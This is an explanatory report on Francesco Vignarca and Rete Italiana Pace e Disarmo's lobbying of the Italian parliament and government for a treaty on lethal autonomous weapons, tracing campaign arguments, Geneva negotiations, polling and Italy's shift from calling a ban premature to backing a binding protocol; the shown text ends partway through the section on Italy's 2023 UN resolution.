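# Francesco Vignarca's lobbying of the Italian parliament and government on lethal autonomous weapons

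## Who Vignarca is and what his network asks of Italy

Francesco Vignarca is an Italian peace campaigner who coordinates the campaigns of Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo, the Italian peace and disarmament network. The network represents the international coalition Stop Killer Robots in Italy. It wants the Italian parliament and government to back a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), while campaigners call them killer robots. The 128 member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discuss these weapons in Geneva, but in November 2026 they again failed to open treaty negotiations.

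Vignarca has a degree in astrophysics and has worked on disarmament for more than twenty years. According to *Francesco Vignarca*, an undated profile by the Forum on the Arms Trade, he became national coordinator of Rete Italiana per il Disarmo, the Italian disarmament network, in 2004. That body merged with Rete della Pace in 2020 to form the present network, and Vignarca became its campaigns coordinator. Killer robots are one of several issues he works on, along with military spending, arms exports, nuclear weapons and armed drones. In 2017 he co-founded Mil€x, an observatory on the Italian defence budget.

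Fisac CGIL, a bank workers' union, lists ACLI, the Christian workers' associations, and AGESCI, the Catholic scouts, among the network's members. In a paper for the general election of September 2022, Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo (2022) described the peace movement as political but non-party. It wanted to talk to everyone, and it looked to the institutions to reconcile the proposals that its member organisations work out. At a Chamber of Deputies hearing on military missions abroad in June 2026, the coordinator Alfio Nicotra and Claudia Lamonaca spoke for the network, according to Archivio Disarmo's *In audizione alla camera la Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo critica tempi* (2026). Because others also speak for the network, its positions may not be ones that Vignarca himself put to politicians.

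### The launch in 2013

The international coalition started in London in April 2013. At its launch, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, through a treaty and national laws.

The Italian branch followed on 13 November. Stop Killer Robots' *High-level outreach in Italy* describes a day of meetings in Rome for Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines. Williams met the foreign minister, Emma Bonino, who kept a copy of Human Rights Watch's 2012 report on autonomous weapons in her office and agreed that Italy should engage in the debate. Williams and Italian campaigners spent almost an hour with the president of the Senate, Pietro Grasso, and Senator Silvana Amati. The day also included a packed Senate hearing, a public meeting with Amati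 and the deputy Giulio Marcon, and a short exchange with the prime minister, Enrico Letta, who expressed interest in the idea of a ban. Italy made its first public statement on autonomous weapons in Geneva that same week.

Rete Italiana per il Disarmo coordinated the Italian campaign, with operational and technical support from Campagna Italiana contro le Mine, the Italian campaign against landmines. Vignarca was the network's national coordinator at the time, but the account of the day does not mention him and quotes another campaigner, Giuseppe Schiavello. The account is good evidence that the campaign had access to the top of the Italian state in its first week, but not that Vignarca was present.

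The landmine campaign supplied a precedent as well as staff. Williams reminded an Italian newspaper that Italy had once been among the world's leading makers of landmines and had then become one of the most active supporters of the ban. The hope was that Italy would take a similar position on autonomous weapons, this time before its industry had much to give up.

Rete Italiana per il Disarmo's *Note sulla campagna "Stop Killer Robots"* (2013) sets out the case for a total ban, following the London demand almost word for word. The network's first objection was that robots might not be able to comply with international humanitarian law, which obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm. When fighters wear no uniform, telling them from civilians can depend on reading a person's intentions, which the network thought hard and perhaps impossible to program.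 Its second objection was that if a robot kills the wrong people, it is unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the maker of a sensor should answer for it. The network also feared an arms race, and expected governments to go to war more readily once fewer of their own soldiers would die.

The network conceded that autonomous weapons might be faster and more precise, and that they do not shoot out of fear or rage. But it argued that they do not feel compassion either, and that semi-autonomous weapons with a person in charge could deliver many of the same benefits.

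The network preferred a ban to regulation because it thought a ban would be clearer and easier to enforce, whereas regulation would let the weapons exist and spread to people who ignore rules. It gave the example of an autocrat facing a revolt, who could use autonomous weapons against his own people when even loyal troops may refuse to fire. The precedent for acting early was the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before anyone had used them. As a first step, the network suggested national moratoria, which a single country could adopt without waiting for the talks in Geneva.

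### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In 2013 the network wrote that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet. It called drones the "preamble" to them, and people still confuse the two.

An autonomous weapon picks the specific target it attacks. For example, a crew might send an aircraft to a road with the instruction to destroy any military truck it detects in the next hour. The crew has chosen the type of target and the place, but the aircraft picks the truck and may destroy it without anyone having seen it. With a remotely piloted drone, a pilot at a distant base watches the video, decides that a truck is a military target and fires. The pilot still chooses the target if software draws a box around the truck to draw attention to it. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), makes this distinction and counts AI that only points things out to an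 operator as assistance.

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. It covers weapons and technological components that operate together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. The lawyer Aurel Sari analyses the description in detail in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

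The word "capable" is important here. In the United Nations transcript of the session, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explains that the test is what a system can do, whatever its purpose or main function. A weapon with an autonomous mode should therefore fall under the description even if its crew usually fires by hand. He also drew a distinction close to the one in the truck example, between a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves and a class of targets from which the system makes its own choice. A system that makes that choice counts as autonomous.

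It remains unclear which components count as part of the weapon. Earlier drafts required them to be "functionally integrated", but the final text only requires them to operate together. The chair thought this made no real difference. Sari doubts this because in a modern network of sensors, software and launchers, the parts that form the "weapon" may change from one attack to the next, and a sensor that could merely supply data for an autonomous strike might need its own legal review.

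### Meaningful human control

The campaign accepts a weapon only if it is under meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand, decide on and be able to stop each use of force. A person can be present and still control very little, for example when there is hardly time to check anything before approving a strike. Fabrizio Battistelli of Archivio Disarmo, a Rome research institute that campaigns alongside the network, described to Il Sole 24 Ore (2026) a mere captain who has ten seconds to say yes or no.

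Negotiators have tried to turn the idea of human control into verifiable requirements. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep two of them in the Geneva text: only a human may change the system's target and mission parameters, and it must be possible to deactivate the weapon. It also wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". If the text said only "control", someone could argue that a machine can exercise it.

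It seems to have lost that point. A week later, In den Bosch presented the result to other diplomats in the session recorded as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and spoke of "control and human judgment". Russia told the same meeting that human control matters but that each state should decide what form it takes. Turkey had already stated for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Hardly any government now speaks against human control as such. The dispute is over whether an outsider could ever show that a state had failed to exercise it.

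### From a total ban to prohibitions and rules

In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots coalition now asks for a binding treaty that prohibits anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those that target people, and sets rules to keep the use of force under meaningful human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which is not part of the campaign, similarly proposed prohibiting systems designed or used to target humans directly and restricting the others to targeting objects that are military by nature.

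This is a retreat from 2013, when the campaign wanted to stop the development, production and use of the whole class of weapons. The newer scheme would ban systems that hunt for people but could still allow one that shoots down incoming missiles, if it complied with the rules.

The Italian campaign first sought a ban and took years to adopt the language of regulation. In the spring of 2018, Arci's *Stop Killer Robots* (2018), a notice from a large Italian cultural association, still gave a preventive ban as the goal. That July, a seminar poster from USPID (2018), the Italian union of scientists for disarmament, contrasted states firmly against the weapons with states that wanted regulated use. Vignarca was one of four promoters of a researchers' appeal from the years before the 2020 merger, Amoroso, Latella and colleagues' *Appello dei ricercatori di intelligenza artificiale, robotica e informatica*,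 which also sought a binding treaty to outlaw these weapons. In January 2026 the network co-hosted a Senate meeting with "international regulation" in its title, according to Archivio Disarmo's *Killer robots, oggi al Senato l'incontro per fermare le armi autonome letali* (2026).

One likely reason for the narrower demand is that autonomous weapons now exist. In a separate working paper, Sari (2026) observes that armed forces have so far used autonomous systems mainly against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. A total ban on all systems capable of autonomous attack would cover equipment that armies already rely on for defence, and few defence ministries would sign it. The narrower demand is easier to put to a government like Italy's. However, the campaign argued in 2013 that rules allow a weapon to exist and spread, and that objection also applies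 to its narrower demand. Prohibiting systems that target people answers the objection only in part, since an attack on a truck can also kill the driver.

### How Geneva decides

The CCW has held yearly meetings on autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 it has done so through the formal expert group. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which briefs the US Congress, the chair drafts a report with conclusions and recommendations, and the states adopt it by consensus. Consensus means that nobody objects, so any one of the 128 states can stop a text. The experts applied this principle to every line of their working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which states at the top that nothing had reached consensus until everything had.

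The rule allowed the experts to finish their "elements of an instrument" in September 2026, but only because they left open whether the instrument would be binding. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that in November Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling its legal status.

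Article 8 of the convention provides a way around a veto. A state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, a negotiating conference must follow. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, one more than the minimum, but they may not all be ready to go around Russia.

This limits what anyone lobbying in Rome can achieve. Italy can speak in favour of a treaty, put its name to proposals, and vote with a majority, but it cannot bring about a treaty by itself.

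### How an outsider can move Italian policy

The Foreign Ministry represents Italy in Geneva through its mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). An association has no vote there or in parliament, so it has to persuade a member of parliament or an official to act, and it has six main ways to do so.

| Route | Who can start it | What it obliges the government to do |
|---|---|---|
| Motion (*mozione*) | In the Chamber of Deputies, a group leader or ten deputies; the whole chamber votes | Follow a line, as a political commitment. No court can enforce it |
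| Committee resolution | A member of the committee, which then votes | The same kind of commitment, with a smaller body behind it |
| Written or oral question | Any single member | Reply, though ministers choose what to say and are often late. Policy need not change |
| Informal hearing | The committee, by inviting a speaker | Nothing |
| Amendment to a bill | A member or the government | Obey it, once both chambers have passed the bill that contains it |
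| Direct contact with the Foreign Ministry | Anyone who can get a meeting | Nothing |

Only the amendment creates law. It can control what Italy buys, funds or exports, but it suits the subject badly because it cannot produce an international agreement. Parliament has binding power over treaties only at the end of the process, when the constitution requires it to authorise the ratification of important ones. Until then, a campaigner mostly has to work with commitments that a minister can ignore, though with some political damage.

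A committee hearing is one of the weaker routes, but it lets a campaigner give proposals to people who can table amendments while a bill is still open. On 3 April 2024 the Chamber's Foreign Affairs and Defence committees heard Vignarca on a government bill to change the law on arms exports, not on autonomous weapons. He left the deputies a paper setting out his proposals, *Documento Riassuntivo delle Considerazioni e delle Proposte* (Vignarca, 2024).

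In November 2025 the Chamber's Foreign Affairs Committee rejected a resolution on nuclear disarmament by the deputy Laura Boldrini, but the vote was still useful. In opposing the resolution, the government officially acknowledged for the first time that Italian aircraft and trained pilots take part in NATO's nuclear deterrence, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Foreign Affairs Committee of the Chamber of Deputies*.

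## How the campaign put its case to parliament and the ministries

Since 2018 the network and its partners have put their case to deputies, senators, the president of the republic and the Foreign Ministry. Vignarca co-promoted an appeal, spoke at two events and was due to speak at a third. The records of the other contacts, including a Chamber hearing in October 2024, list the organisations but not him.

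### What the campaign argues

Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo's *Appello dei ricercatori di intelligenza artificiale, robotica e informatica e discipline collegate* is the most compact statement of the Italian campaign's case. Vignarca promoted the researchers' appeal with Daniele Amoroso of the law department at Cagliari, the computer scientist Diego Latella and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science in Naples. The four welcome AI in general and even list national defence among the fields it could improve. They object to autonomous weapons because a machine decides whether someone lives or dies, and because the victim can no longer appeal to the humanity that enemies share.

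This argument does not depend on how well the machine works. A sniper who may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier washing in a river can still decide not to, whereas a perfectly accurate autonomous weapon would fire. One can object that a soldier killed by artillery from twenty kilometres away has nobody to appeal to either. The campaign can answer that a gunner at least decided to fire, but war was often impersonal before anyone automated it.

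The argument about civilians depends on the technology. Tommaso Natoli of the Italian Red Cross told a Senate meeting in January 2026 that nobody can guarantee the protection of civilians if autonomous systems choose the targets. Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues (2025) give technical reasons in *Lo stato dell'Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione*. An enemy can corrupt the data that a system learns from or manipulate what it perceives, and even its makers may be unable to explain why it took a person for a target. Better engineering could weaken this argument, though enemies will also improve their methods of attack.

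The network had already asked in 2013 who would answer for a wrongful killing. The appeal's promoters add that autonomous weapons can break the chain of command, which courts use to trace responsibility for a war crime. Fabrizio Battistelli, the president of Archivio Disarmo, expands the list of people who might be responsible in IRIAD Review's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2024), adding the politician who chose to adopt the system and the official who placed the order for it. Everyone on the list made a decision, but perhaps nobody decided on the attack that went wrong. Riccardo Noury, the spokesman of Amnesty International Italia, says the victims may therefore have no one to take to court.

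The promoters also feared for peace between states. They thought autonomous weapons would speed up wars and that hostile systems would react to one another in ways people could neither follow nor stop. If each side's weapons respond to the other's within seconds, a false alarm could become a battle before any officer understood it. The promoters believed that little time remained to stop the race for these weapons.

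Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Intelligenza artificiale vs intelligenza popolare*, return to the network's old fear that governments would go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers died. Since Vietnam, the American armed forces have looked for ways to fight without losing soldiers, and autonomous weapons would be the next step. If the weapons worked as promised, they would remove what the two sociologists consider the most solid barrier to a government's use of force. A defence minister would probably find this the hardest part of the case to accept, because it treats the weapons' main attraction as a danger.

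### From the 2018 seminar to the 2022 election

On 5 July 2018 Rete Italiana per il Disarmo and the scientists' union USPID, with help from Archivio Disarmo, held a seminar in Palazzo Theodoli-Bianchelli, a Chamber of Deputies building in Rome. USPID's *Killer robots* (2018) contains the programme and a note on the seminar's aims. The organisers complained that parliament had dealt with autonomous weapons only once, in December 2017, when it failed to approve the deputy Stefano Quintarelli's motion for a ban. They wanted to bring the subject back to parliament and to explore an Italian law and a more active role for Italy abroad.

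The first panel, with Tamburrini, the economist Raul Caruso and Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX, was on how the weapons would affect law, ethics and war. The organisers then set aside 45 minutes to discuss which position Italy would take, and put Vignarca on the programme with two members of the Chamber's Defence Committee, Luca Frusone of the Five Star Movement and Erasmo Palazzotto of the left-wing Free and Equal. They had also invited Lia Quartapelle of the Democratic Party, a member of the Foreign Affairs Committee.

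The guests were a sensible choice, because Frusone's party had entered government a month earlier and the three deputies covered both relevant committees. But the programme was written before the event, so it only shows whom the organisers hoped would come. No document links a later parliamentary question or motion to the seminar.

The researchers' appeal came soon afterwards. It is undated, but its promoters call the CCW meeting of 25–29 March 2019 the next one, so they must have written it after the August 2018 meeting, which the seminar's organisers were still expecting. They asked the Italian government and parliament to take a firm stand against autonomous weapons, starting at the March meeting, and to join the states and national parliaments that already wanted a binding treaty to ban them.

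Supporters could sign by writing to the network's secretariat. The text includes neither the number of signatures nor any names beyond those of the four promoters, so it is hard to judge how much weight it carried. A minister would have found it difficult to dismiss several hundred Italian AI researchers, but would have been much less surprised to hear from four specialists who had worked on the subject for years.

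Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo made the same demand before the general election of 25 September 2022. Its paper *Pace, disarmo, nonviolenza* asked Italy to join with as many countries as possible in promoting a preventive ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, and said that no artificial intelligence should have the power to decide whether a human being lives or dies. This was the last of eight disarmament demands, after those on military spending, the conversion of the arms industry, the military's effect on the climate, nuclear weapons, arms exports, explosive weapons in towns and the arming of Italy's drones. Vignarca appears in the paper only as the contact for the network's campaigns.

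### The round table of December 2023

Archivio Disarmo and two departments of Sapienza University in Rome held a round table on AI, peace and war on 6 December 2023. The main speaker was Giorgio Parisi, who won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics. Sapienza's programme lists Vignarca as speaking for both the network and Stop Killer Robots, alongside Tamburrini. The audience was mostly physics and sociology students, and the programme listed no politicians.

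At the event, Vignarca made his most specific diplomatic proposal on record. According to IRIAD Review, he suggested bringing international control of military AI before the G7 working group on shared security, peace and nuclear disarmament. The idea was clever because Italy was about to take over the G7 presidency for 2024, which gave it some say over the agenda, and because the proposal did not need Russia's consent. Its obvious limit was that the G7 can issue declarations but cannot write a treaty that binds other countries.

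Pope Francis raised autonomous weapons at the G7 summit on 14 June 2024, telling the leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He had his own reasons for doing so, and nothing connects the speech to Vignarca's proposal.

In a press release about the round table, Archivio Disarmo quoted Vignarca as saying that the impact of these weapons is "more political than technological". He argued that leaving war to automated weapons would lead to dehumanisation and a lack of responsibility. He called the campaign preventive because it aimed to ensure meaningful human control before anyone developed such a weapon.

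### Two meetings in October 2024

On 8 October 2024 President Sergio Mattarella received a delegation from Archivio Disarmo, which had arranged the visit with the network. The delegation, which explained the ethical and strategic risks of autonomous weapons, included Peter Asaro, vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that belongs to the campaign. Asaro was in Rome that week to collect a peace prize from Archivio Disarmo on behalf of Stop Killer Robots. The Italian president does not run foreign policy, so the meeting gave the campaign more prestige than influence over Italy's vote in Geneva.

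On 29 October Archivio Disarmo, the network and Amnesty International Italia spoke at an informal hearing of the Chamber's Foreign Affairs Committee, where they presented the campaign at the United Nations for limits on autonomous weapons. This is the clearest case of the network raising the subject directly with a parliamentary committee, but Battistelli and colleagues, who report both meetings, do not name Vignarca at either. They also report no vote or commitment after the hearing.

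The network could get further when a bill was before parliament, as Vignarca's own hearing on arms exports in April 2024 shows. Vignarca (2024), in *Audizione informale di Francesco Vignarca*, told the deputies that the Democratic Party, the Five Star Movement and the Greens and Left Alliance had turned many of the network's proposals into amendments in the Senate. Even Stefania Craxi, who was steering the bill for the majority, had tabled some amendments that followed the network's suggestions. The Senate still rejected nearly all of the opposition's amendments and several important ones from Craxi.

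Its support in parliament on autonomous weapons looks weak by comparison. In July 2022 Stop Killer Robots launched a pledge for members of parliament to support human control over the use of force and negotiations on a binding treaty. By 2025 it had 132 signatories, of whom 47 were Austrian, 20 French and 17 German. Only three were Italian, although Italy elects 600 members of parliament. Signing is easy for a politician and does not commit the government to anything, so the low number suggests that few Italian members had taken up the cause, or that nobody had asked them to sign.

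In the British branch of the campaign, the United Nations Association in the UK worked with members of all the main parties in 2021 and 2022 and contributed to more than 20 written questions and ten speeches in parliament. For Italy, Battistelli and colleagues list the two meetings of October 2024 as the main contacts with institutions between 2020 and 2025. Written questions would have been an easy way to make Italian ministers explain their position.

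### A study with the Foreign Ministry's money

The partners also had ties to the Foreign Ministry. In 2020 it supported a study by Archivio Disarmo and USPID on what Italy and Europe could do to bring about an international agreement on autonomous weapons. It later helped to fund their large study of military AI and how to regulate it, published in September 2025.

Battistelli directed the 2025 study. Tamburrini and Latella, two of Vignarca's partners in the researchers' appeal, wrote chapters of it, but Vignarca wrote none of it. The study therefore gave his allies a way to reach the ministry, but it does not count as his own lobbying.

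Battistelli and colleagues recommend binding international rules on military AI that rest on four "pillars":

- meaningful human control
- transparency about how decisions come about
- clear legal responsibility
- the active involvement of civil society

The last of these would give organisations like their own a permanent place in the process. They also think the Red Cross's combination of prohibitions and restrictions is a useful starting point but needs updating as the technology changes.

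The study also exposes a problem with the campaign's main demand, since a treaty that covers only autonomous weapons might not address the loss of human control over decision-support systems. These systems suggest targets but leave the attack to people or to other weapons. The study describes them as more important and more widely used at present than autonomous weapons, and cites the Israeli army's use of algorithms to draw up lists of targets in Gaza. An operator under stress and time pressure tends to trust the machine and approve its suggestions without checking them, which makes human control an "empty ritual". The study calls for the same standard of control for both kinds of system, which would be more consistent but would also require much more of the armed forces.

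Whether the ministry acted on this advice is a separate question. The study carries a disclaimer that its positions do not necessarily represent the ministry's. But the ministry paid for research twice, which shows that officials were willing to support critics of autonomous weapons and give them a respectable platform. This was a modest achievement, but more than the campaign got from most of its meetings with politicians.

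### The Senate meeting of January 2026

During 2025 Stop Killer Robots focused on winning over national parliaments and offered its member organisations up to 5,000 dollars per project. On 15 January 2026, as part of the international campaign, the network and Archivio Disarmo held a public meeting at the Senate, hosted by Tino Magni, a senator from the opposition Greens and Left Alliance. The organisers wanted to revive the Italian debate, involve members of all parliamentary groups and press Italy to take an active part in future negotiations.

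The organisers brought well-known people. Parisi called it ethically unacceptable for algorithms to decide who is an enemy and which civilian to spare, but conceded that states at war may see this as a "good". Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, asked for clear commitments, a timetable and formal negotiations. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, a former head of the Pontifical Academy for Life, was most worried about combining AI with nuclear weapons. Marco Carlizzi, the chairman of the fund manager Etica Sgr, argued that investors should help restrain the militarisation of new technology.

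Battistelli's contribution was the most useful for drafting a treaty. He wanted the treaty to regulate research and development now, and later to ban the use of systems without meaningful human control. He also disputed the American and Russian view that existing humanitarian law is enough, saying its principles are necessary but too general to work without specific rules.

Speaking in the Senate, Vignarca repeated almost word for word what he had said at Sapienza two years earlier, that people who work for peace must act to help build rules. At Sapienza he had stressed that the campaign was preventive, but he now warned that AI was bringing weapons "ever closer to total autonomy". His quoted words called on the peace movement to act, even though it was the senators who had votes.

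The meeting also probably did not reach all parliamentary groups. In its press release, Archivio Disarmo quoted eight speakers, none of them a member of parliament, and named no senator except Magni. Other senators may have been in the audience. A motion needs votes from the governing majority, so a supportive senator from the majority would have helped the campaign more than another distinguished speaker who already agreed with it.

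### Do Italians want a ban?

The campaign can also tell politicians that the public supports its position. For the ministry-funded study, Archivio Disarmo commissioned the polling company Demetra to survey a representative sample of 802 Italians online. Battistelli and Farruggia report the results, dated 3 February 2025.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Should armies use autonomous weapons? | 74% against, 15% in favour |
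| When would their use be justified? | 60% never; 18% against purely military targets; 12% as a last resort; 9% to reduce losses in one's own army |
| Should people control decisions to attack? | 65% always; 21% said such weapons should not exist; 8% would let the weapons act independently |
| What is the best way to regulate them? | 23% the United Nations; 21% multilateral negotiations and treaties; 20% the European Union; 17% mobilising public opinion |

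Opposition is broad, and men and women gave nearly the same answers, which is unusual for a question about the use of force. Among people over 65, 84% were against, but so were 67% of those aged 18 to 24. In Archivio Disarmo's previous survey, in 2019, 69% were against. With a sample this size the margin of error is about three points either way, so some of the increase could be chance.

Respondents also shared most of the campaign's fears. The most common worry, at 77%, was that terrorists or criminals would use autonomous weapons. Another 72% thought it likely that nobody would be clearly responsible for deadly mistakes, 68% expected a greater risk of war, and 61% agreed that the weapons would increase civilian casualties. The exception was use by authoritarian governments, which 47% thought unlikely, although an autocrat turning such weapons on his own people was one of the network's main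 examples in 2013.

None of these questions was about whether Italy should support a ban. The closest answer was that autonomous weapons should not exist, which only 21% chose. Another 65% want human control at all times, and since a weapon that a person always controls is not really autonomous, the two groups could be combined to show that 86% reject attacks without human control. This is strong support for the rule the campaign now wants in a treaty, but weaker evidence for the total ban it wanted in 2013, because many of the 65% might accept an automated weapon that a person supervises.

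These opinions may not be firm. Of the respondents, 35% said they knew nothing about autonomous weapons and another 50% said they knew little. People who have hardly thought about a subject can change their minds when they hear the other side, for instance that a system which shoots down missiles has to react faster than a person can. In July 2026 Battistelli told Il Sole 24 Ore that opinion studies around the world show great scepticism about autonomous weapons, a careful description that also fits the Italian results.

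The answers on regulation may be the most useful to someone lobbying in Rome. Nearly two thirds of respondents preferred the United Nations, the European Union or international negotiations, and at most 19% trusted national parliaments and governments. A deputy could cite this in favour of a treaty, but also as an excuse for leaving the matter to the talks in Geneva.

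## How the government answered, from "premature" to support for a treaty

In 2018 the Italian government still thought that existing law could deal with autonomous weapons and that a ban would be premature. By September 2025 it wanted a new, binding protocol to the CCW. In November 2026 Stop Killer Robots provisionally counted Italy among the states asking for binding negotiations. The change is real, but part of it comes from the campaigners, who had already stopped insisting that a treaty ban the whole class of weapons when Italy came to support one.

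### Why Italy called a ban premature

USPID and its partners quoted Italy's position in their invitation to the July 2018 seminar. Italy considered a total ban or other general limits on fully autonomous technology "premature", but found it "very valuable" to keep talking in the CCW. It also thought humanitarian law was good enough to judge the legality of weapons case by case. The organisers did not date the quotation or name the official behind it.

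Gianfranco Incarnato, then Italy's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, set out the government's case more fully at the Geneva talks in April 2018. In *General exchange of views*, he argued that humanitarian law applies fully to every weapon, including autonomous ones that nobody has built yet (Incarnato, 2018). He said that people should make the final decision to use lethal force and keep "relevant control" over their weapons, but that governments should not hold back civilian research with excessive regulation, since much of the technology has both civilian and military uses.

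In that speech, Incarnato called a political declaration of basic principles an "interesting proposal" and was open to other options. He did not call a ban premature or rule out a treaty. A declaration would have created no legal duties, so it was far from what the campaign wanted. Still, his position was milder than the one the seminar's organisers described three months later, when they wrote that Italy opposed both a ban and regulation.

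Italy had reasons other than delay for preferring the CCW. Incarnato valued it because diplomats, lawyers and soldiers meet there, weigh humanitarian concerns against military necessity and listen to civil society. But in October 2017 Italy (2017) told the United Nations it regretted that financial problems had prevented any formal CCW meeting so far that year. In the same statement it strongly supported all agreements that restrict or prohibit weapons contrary to humanitarian law. Italy therefore had no objection in principle to banning a weapon, and the argument was about whether autonomous weapons needed a ban yet.

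In March 2018, Natalino Ronzitti of the Istituto Affari Internazionali, a foreign policy institute in Rome, reviewed the debate in *Uso e sviluppo delle armi autonome*, a briefing for parliament and the Foreign Ministry. He explained that governments could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. Britain and the United States held that such weapons did not exist and so could not be regulated. Ronzitti considered a definition indispensable, but admitted that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons does not define a nuclear weapon.

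Incarnato proposed concentrating on fully autonomous offensive systems, which he said did not exist yet. This would have suited the Italian navy. Italy makes Dardo, a shipborne defence against missiles. Once a crew switches on a system of this kind, it selects and engages targets by itself. Ronzitti cites an American naval study that counted 45 countries with such systems and did not class them as autonomous weapons. A treaty based on Incarnato's proposal would probably not have covered any of them. But the law that Italy relied on gives little support for separating offensive systems from defensive ones, because, as Ronzitti points out, the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol also counts violence in defence as an attack.

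### Is existing law enough?

The government's legal argument is stronger than campaigners sometimes acknowledge. If a weapon cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, firing it into a crowd is already illegal, and a new treaty would only repeat the prohibition. If it can tell them apart, the humanitarian case for a ban is much weaker. Incarnato accepted that fully autonomous weapons "pose problems of compatibility" with humanitarian law. On this view, those problems are a reason to apply existing law but do not show that states need new law.

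Article 36 of the additional protocol requires states to examine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, but each state examines its own weapons. Incarnato was proud of the Italian procedure. He said the 2010 code of military organisation requires the Ministry of Defence to get approval from the defence committees of both chambers before it sets aside money for a new weapon or starts buying it. The committees judge the purchase against criteria that include humanitarian law, and the public can read their assessment.

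Even if the procedure works as well as Incarnato said, it covers only Italy's weapons. An Italian soldier or civilian would also want to know that other countries had checked theirs. Ronzitti observes that some states bound by Article 36 carry out no reviews, while the United States does so even though it hasn't joined the protocol.

A review before purchase also cannot establish how an army will use the weapon. A system that is harmless to civilians when it shoots at missiles over the open sea might be unlawful in a town. Ronzitti thought the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters was probably the hardest to satisfy. The weapon would have to recognise a military target and break off the attack if the target turned out to be civilian. He considered this highly problematic, "if not impossible", without human intervention. On that reading, existing law already comes close to requiring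 the human control that the campaign wants, at least where civilians are present.

But it does not spell out what such control involves. The duty to spare civilians does not tell an officer how long to look at a target before approving it, or how large an area a weapon may search on its own. This supports Battistelli's point at the Senate meeting in January 2026 that general principles are not enough. He was criticizing the United States and Russia, but the criticism would also have applied to Italy in 2018. According to Archivio Disarmo, he added that armies systematically violate the protection of civilians. Specific rules would make violations easier to show, although an army that ignores the old rules may ignore new ones too.

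The Martens clause, which states wrote into a Hague Convention of 1907, applies to situations that no specific rule of humanitarian law covers. It leaves civilians and fighters under the protection of the "laws of humanity" and the demands of public conscience. Ronzitti doubted that the clause could stand in for proper rules on autonomous weapons, because it is so general. Battistelli had a similar objection to the principles as a whole.

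A state that uses an autonomous weapon unlawfully must make good the damage and cannot blame the machine, so existing law on responsibility is stronger in this respect than the campaign's slogans suggest. Punishing a person is harder, and Ronzitti found that the experts in Geneva had no adequate answer on whom to hold guilty.

The government's side also had a reply to the campaign's favourite precedent, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons told the Geneva meetings that the laser protocol prohibits only lasers meant to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers that could blind someone by accident, so states gave up only one cruel use of the technology. This is a good objection to the total ban the campaign demanded in 2013, but it hardly applies to the campaign's narrower demand today.

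### The Quintarelli motion of December 2017

Parliament had a chance to change the government's line before Incarnato's speech, when the Chamber debated Quintarelli's motion for a ban in December 2017.

On 21 August 2017 Quintarelli wrote to an Italian mailing list about an appeal to the United Nations from 116 specialists, including Elon Musk, for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. "Well done," he wrote, and added a link to item 1-01620 in the Chamber's database, which is probably his motion. One subscriber, Andrea (2017), in *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for outright ban of killer robots*, replied by recommending an academic chapter that argued against a categorical ban. The chapter concluded that lawyers should continue to judge the weapons case by case, which was also the Italian government's position.

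According to USPID, the Chamber approved "rather generic" texts instead of Quintarelli's ban, though the organisers thought these at least pointed in the campaign's direction. All of this rests on a brief account that the organisers, who wanted a ban, wrote seven months later. They gave no vote totals and did not explain what opinion the government had expressed or what the approved texts committed the government to. Their account therefore does not show whether the motion lost narrowly, or whether the Chamber rejected the idea of a ban or only Quintarelli's wording.

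A campaigner can still use a generic text to remind a minister of it later, but this one came at a bad time because the president dissolved parliament at the end of that month. Italians elected a new parliament in March 2018. When Incarnato listed the key elements of Italy's position in April, he mentioned parliament only for its part in approving new weapons, not for any new commitment the Chamber had imposed on the government about autonomous weapons.

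The motion was Quintarelli's, and no document shows that Vignarca or his network helped write it. The network co-organised the 2018 seminar but claimed no credit for the motion in the invitation, where it would have been natural to do so.

### From a resolution to a protocol

Italy gave the first firm sign of change in the autumn of 2023, when it co-sponsored a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The committee adopted the resolution, its first on the subject, which Austria had introduced. The network noted Italy's co-sponsorship in a statement published by Atlas of Wars. Co-sponsoring shows stronger support than voting in favour, because a government puts its name to the text.

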